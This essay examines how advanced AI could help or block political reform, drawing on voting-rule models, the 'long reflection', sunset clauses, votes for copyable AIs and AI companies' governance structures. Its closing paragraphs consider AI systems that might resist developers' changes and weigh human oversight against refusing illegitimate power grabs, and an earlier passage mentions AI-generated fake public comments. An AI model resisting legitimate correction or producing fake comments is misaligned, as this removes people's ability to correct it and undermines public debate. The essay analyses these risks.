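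AI could still help reformers in such cases. It might help them find a way around the veto, as supporters of repealing Prohibition did when they chose state conventions over legislatures. Some states have agreed to give their electors to the winner of the national popular vote once the participating states have 270 electors between them, but at the 2024 election they had only 209. AI could also make it cheaper to organise the many people who favour the change but rarely base their vote on it.

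Reformers can sometimes buy off the people who could veto a reform. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament agreed to pay the slave owners £20 million and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. AI could help reformers and those with a veto work out such deals. But it is much harder to compensate a party for losing power, because it would need that power to enforce the deal later.

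People who benefit from the present system can use AI too. In 2017, before today's chatbots existed, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them supporting the repeal, and a single college student produced 7.7 million opposing it. AI could make fake comments much more convincing, and a regulator that could no longer tell which comments were real might start ignoring all of them.

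### Who gets the better AI?

Equal access to AI would help reformers more with tasks that take a fixed amount of work than with tasks where they have to outproduce their opponents. Suppose a campaign has 10 staff, its opponents have 100, and AI makes everyone ten times as productive. If drafting a bill and following it through committee used to take 50 people, the campaign can now do it. But if the outcome depends on which side can produce more advertisements, lawsuits and lobbying, its opponents can still produce ten times as much. If only the opponents can use the best systems, the campaign falls further behind.

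Reformers do not need the strongest AI for everything. Li and colleagues' chatbot ran on a model that anyone can download, and small models can also be fairly persuasive. The strongest systems would matter more in direct contests, where one side might use them to find weaknesses in the other's legal case or break into its computers. But sharing those systems widely also has dangers. Bullock and colleagues fear that AGI could make a state too powerful for its citizens to restrain, but also that private groups with AGI could make a state too weak to govern. If people stopped obeying the government, voters could not correct much through it.

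Reformers would also need access to government records, because even an excellent AI cannot find a failing policy in data that a ministry keeps secret. It also matters who controls an AI mediator. Tessler and colleagues point out that the designers of a system like the Habermas Machine can change how it counts people's preferences, for example to give minorities more weight. A government could instead give its own supporters more weight, and participants would struggle to notice unless it published the counting rule, their opinions and the statements the machine rejected.

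## How could institutions be kept open to change?

If a government publishes how its AI counts people's preferences, citizens can check the count, but somebody still has to decide who may change the counting rule. Constitutions and AI companies face the same problem. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that could be altered only by endorsed sources of change, such as voting, but it would face this problem too.

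Such an institution could withstand a coup or a drift in its AI's goals, but its designers would have to write down who may vote, what makes a vote free, and who may change those rules. If citizens could change any rule by majority vote, a majority could take citizenship away from its opponents. If the designers bar voters from changing the definition of citizenship, they prevent this, but they also prevent anyone from extending the vote to a group they overlooked, which in the 1790s would have included nearly all women. If a special court may change the definition, somebody has to appoint the court. However many levels the designers add, the top one either cannot change or is controlled by people with no higher authority over them.

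### Rules that would survive their own vote

Economists have studied part of this problem by asking which voting rules would survive a vote on whether to keep them. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a rule *self-stable* if no proposal to replace it could win under the rule itself. The rules they compare differ only in how many votes a change needs. Voters don't know what future proposals will be, so they judge each rule by how often they expect it to give them the result they want.

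In one example, six members of a ten-person society each expect to support 99 percent of proposals, and the other four expect to support only 1 percent. The six would prefer that changes require four votes, while the cautious four would prefer eight. Under simple majority rule, the six have enough votes to lower the threshold to four. But the cautious four can then raise it to eight, and the six are too few to lower it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable, meaning that too few members would vote to replace them.

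Some societies have no self-stable threshold. In a five-person example from Barberà and Jackson, three members would always lower the threshold from three votes to two, and the other two would always raise it back to three. Ruling out thresholds below a majority prevents such cycles. Simple majority rule is also self-stable when everyone is equally likely to favour change, even if that likelihood is very low.

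Many countries make their constitutions harder to change than their ordinary laws. A voting rule is self-stable if no alternative would win enough votes to replace it. Simple majority rule for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if replacing it takes a unanimous vote, but not always if it takes two-thirds. The opposite arrangement, in which a rule is easier to change than to satisfy, is fragile. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. That year, 53.4 percent voted to lower it to 55 percent, a share too small to pass a school bond even under the new rule.

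### When would a small group share power?

Barberà and Jackson assume that every vote counts equally. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) drops this assumption and gets much bleaker results when voters can propose giving some people more power than others, or giving one person all of it.

If five people decide by majority, and each is equally likely to be for or against any proposal, each gets the result they want about 69 percent of the time. Any three of them have enough votes to exclude the other two. If they do, and then decide by majority among themselves, each of the three gets the result they want 75 percent of the time, while each of the excluded two gets it 50 percent of the time.

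Gafni asks which voting rules would survive a vote to replace them, no matter what beliefs the voters shared about future decisions. If indifferent voters always vote to keep the present rule, only three forms survive among the standard kinds of voting rule: a dictator, three people deciding by majority, and one person with a veto who needs the support of at least one of certain others. If indifferent voters might back a change instead, even these do not always survive.

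Any standard voting rule can survive if voters hold certain beliefs, so this isn't a forecast that democracies will collapse. Gafni's voters also look only one step ahead and care only about getting their way, whereas real voters may think it wrong to exclude their neighbours. When Gafni lets groups of four or five look further ahead, some less concentrated rules survive too, because voters can see that a tempting change might lead to a worse one.

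Simple majority rule among an odd number of voters also survives under any shared beliefs if replacing it takes unanimity. But a single voter could then block every reform of the voting system, including extending the vote to more people. Gafni also doubts that such protection would always work in practice, because the ordinary voting rule still decides budgets, appointments and emergency measures. A majority that controls these can leave the unanimity rule formally in force but without effect.

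In an extension of the model, rulers care about both their share of the spoils and whether their group makes the right decisions. Adding members shrinks each share, but a larger group is more likely to be right. Suppose each member is right 60 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and the group decides by majority. Three rulers would then be right about 65 percent of the time, and a group of 101 about 98 percent. If the spoils are worth 40 points in total and good decisions are worth up to 60 points to each ruler, each of the three can expect about 52 points by keeping power and 59 by sharing it with the larger group. If the spoils are worth 70 points and good decisions up to 30, each can expect about 43 points by keeping power and only about 30 by sharing it.

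If AI advice makes each ruler right 95 percent of the time, then with the original 40 and 60 points, each of the three can expect 73 points, compared with 60 in the larger group, so they have no reason to share power. Gafni likewise suggests that AI that improves voters' decisions could make the stable elite much smaller. Acemoglu and Robinson considered fear of revolution the main reason elites extended the vote. Good enough AI might remove that reason too, leaving an elite that neither fears other people nor needs their judgement.

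The outcome also depends on how many people hold power at the start. In one version of the model, a dictatorship, a small oligarchy and a committee of 217 are all stable. Very large groups shrink to the committee of 217, but a dictatorship never expands. If this is roughly right, preserving wide participation is much easier than restoring it.

### Time to reflect, or a better place to decide from

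Even with a good voting rule, people can still make a hasty decision that nobody can undo. The long reflection in Ord's plan is meant to prevent this, and MacAskill has suggested that it could be worth spending many centuries on this reflection before we lock in our values or spread to other stars.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a *viatopia*, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who has no idea what career to choose. His provisional list of features includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, help better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

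MacAskill prefers this to planning an ideal society, because past utopias often look terrible to later generations. He also prefers it to what Popper called piecemeal engineering, or fixing the most urgent problems one by one. His reason is that superintelligent AI would bring many huge problems at once, and people would have to make trade-offs between them, such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

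Goldstein and Salib worry that both proposals sound liberal but might require illiberal force. At 3 percent annual growth, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. A society that wanted to spend those 200 years preparing for such a change would first have to prevent it, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. If the long reflection is only the debate that liberal societies already have, it is unclear what the proposal adds. A superintelligent AI might do all the reflecting in an hour, but if people disagreed with its conclusions, the AI would have to try to persuade them, which might fail, or somebody would have to impose the conclusions by force.

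Defenders of the long reflection can reply that it only requires postponing irreversible steps. The economy could grow and medicine could improve while nobody launched spacecraft to other stars. Liberal states already enforce similarly narrow bans, such as those on private nuclear weapons. But a ban on settling other stars would have to bind every country and company for centuries, because a single launch might be impossible to reverse. A body strong enough to stop every launch could probably stop many other activities too, so the worry about force remains.

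The reflection would also need a rule for ending it. If one majority vote could end it permanently, and there were a 1 percent chance each year of a rash vote to do so, the reflection would have only about a 13 percent chance of lasting 200 years. Requiring several votes, held years apart, would reduce this risk. It would do less to prevent the gradual change that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, in which people slowly become more confident in their values and less likely to depart from them, without ever deciding to lock them in.

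Goldstein and Salib object to the formal definition of viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. They imagine a small, well-meaning group that could seize power and end democracy, with a 20 percent chance of eventually creating a society worth 50 percent of the maximum. Keeping liberal democracy would certainly produce one worth 45 percent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 percent, but only the coup has any chance of reaching the threshold. They are not sure which option MacAskill's view would recommend.

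The best reply is that the definition describes a place to aim for, not a rule for choosing how to get there. Someone who cares how good the future is should take the 45 percent. The coup would also close off many futures and end public debate, contrary to MacAskill's own list. These points answer the example, but a movement that treated the threshold as its target might still gamble on reaching it. Goldstein and Salib accept that their own liberalism may be one kind of viatopia. If so, most of the remaining disagreement is about how much to trust existing institutions to reach viatopia.

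### Making powers expire

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This helps reformers because the law's supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas its opponents would otherwise need one to repeal it. In 1994, the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Expiry removes any law that lacks active support, whether or not the law is good.

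Sunset clauses often fail because legislatures routinely renew laws. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave several new surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006, it made most of them permanent. A government could also use the powers to pressure the people who vote on renewal. The clauses therefore work best when the powers are narrow and the renewal vote comes early. They are a bad way to protect the right to vote, because that right could lapse, as it could have under Jefferson's plan.

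*Periodic re-ratification* avoids that problem if the existing rules stay in force until voters approve new ones. New York asks its voters every twenty years (Jefferson proposed nineteen) whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. This lets voters bypass legislators who don't want to change the rules they were elected under. But in 2017 more than four-fifths of voters said no. People who want to change one part of a constitution may reasonably fear what a convention would do to the rest.

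Legislatures have long used expiry dates to control armies. Since 1689, the British Parliament has made its laws on military discipline temporary, and the US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. A legislature could likewise make permission to operate AI police and soldiers expire unless it voted to renew it. Human soldiers will eventually go home if nobody pays them, but AI soldiers don't work for wages, so expiry would restrain them only if they obeyed the law or somebody outside the government could switch them off.

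### Dividing control and spreading advice

Dividing control of AI would make it harder for one person to misuse it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a system of checks and balances among the people, the state, businesses and some AI systems. They claim that some AI systems now influence society much as institutions do, but not that these systems are persons. They would look separately at who holds economic, physical and official power, and who shapes what people know and the stories they hear. This could reveal that a company with no official authority supplies most of the information officials use. But an AI system that a company trains and runs is not an independent check on that company.

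More checks also make reform harder. Suppose three independent bodies control changes to a government's AI. Each has a 10 percent chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control, and a 70 percent chance of approving a worthwhile reform. If all three must agree, the dictator has a 0.1 percent chance of success, but the reform has only a 34 percent chance of passing. If two are enough, the dictator's chance rises to 2.8 percent and the reform's to 78 percent. A government could require all three bodies to approve changes to who commands the AI, and two to approve any other change.

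Goldstein and Salib approve of MacAskill's proposal to give citizens broad access to superintelligent AI advisers. The advisers would protect people's ability to notice bad decisions and argue against them, but the proposal would fail if the government or the supplier could secretly shape the advice. Even an honest adviser would be risky if everybody used the same one, because nobody would object to its mistakes. Advisers from several developers would reduce that risk.

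### Votes for AIs that can be copied

It takes eighteen years to raise a new voter but perhaps seconds to copy an AI. Goldstein and Salib point out that if every copy had a vote, AIs could quickly outnumber people, and whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election.

Something similar already happens in organisations that run on blockchains, where members vote with tokens they can buy and sell. Gafni cites research on four large organisations of this kind where the three or four biggest token holders could together decide almost every vote. In a wider study, the balance of voting power shifted shortly before the decision in more than 14 percent of cases.

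Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that do a particular person's bidding, because they would in effect give that person extra votes. If AIs with goals of their own could vote, the law could limit how many copies anyone made or cap the AIs' combined share of the vote. A cap would stop AIs from outvoting everybody else, but they could still decide close elections. Suppose 100 million people vote and AI votes can make up at most 10 percent of the total, or about 11 million. If people split 52 to 48, the margin is 4 million votes, and AIs that all voted the same way could reverse the result. Whoever made the most copies would also control the AI share, unless all copies of one system shared a single vote.

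Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules should be in the constitution, out of reach of an ordinary majority. They expect all sides to accept them, since a race to create voters could destroy elections for everyone. But they also say the right design depends on whether AIs have interests that matter morally. If AIs do, a permanent cap could deny millions of them a fair say and leave them without the votes to change it. A constitution could instead entrench only the principle that nobody gains voting power by making copies, and let later legislatures decide which AIs may vote.

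### Who may revise an AI's values?

AI systems could influence reform long before they had the vote, because people already ask them for political advice. Developers choose which values to train into these systems. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Both companies have revised these documents and can do so again.

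Publishing the values that an AI company wants its models to follow lets outsiders criticise those values and compare them with how the models behave, but it doesn't give the public a vote on them. In 2025, OpenAI asked about a thousand people around the world to judge possible responses from its models. It then changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, but OpenAI decided which changes to make. Revising such a document also doesn't guarantee that the next model will follow it.

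Control of the document therefore depends on who controls the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes an unusual division of control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders hold the remaining votes, so they generally cannot change the result.

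*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders' control and the trust's control both have limits. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the company for 90 days, a kind of sunset clause. If most founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. Outsiders cannot easily tell how, because the trust agreement is not public, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. In the same post, loops presumes that some large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust, and notes that trustees choose their own successors.

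Anthropic is close to being an institution that only endorsed sources can change. Investors who wanted a more profitable but less careful Claude would find it hard to replace the board. The same protection leaves the public with no formal way to remove trustees or founders who make a mistake, though people can stop using Claude or ask legislators to regulate it.

Legal control can also fail in practice. According to a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, reported in Fortune (2026), only three companies have ever given guardians of their mission the power to override investors, and two of those arrangements have run into serious trouble. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within a week. The directors had the legal right to remove him but could not run the company without its employees.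 If AI did most of the employees' work, a future board might find it easier to enforce its decisions, including bad ones.

Companies could make revisions easier to contest by publishing them months before training a model on them and by letting outside experts check the result. Legislatures could require both for changes that affect elections or human control of AI. The public would then have time to object before millions of copies were in use, though it would not have a veto.

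How an AI responds to attempts to change it also matters. If it accepted every change, it would serve anyone who took over the company that developed it, but the developers could not correct their early mistakes if it resisted them all. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, but also to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Claude therefore has to judge which instructions are legitimate, using guidance that Anthropic wrote.
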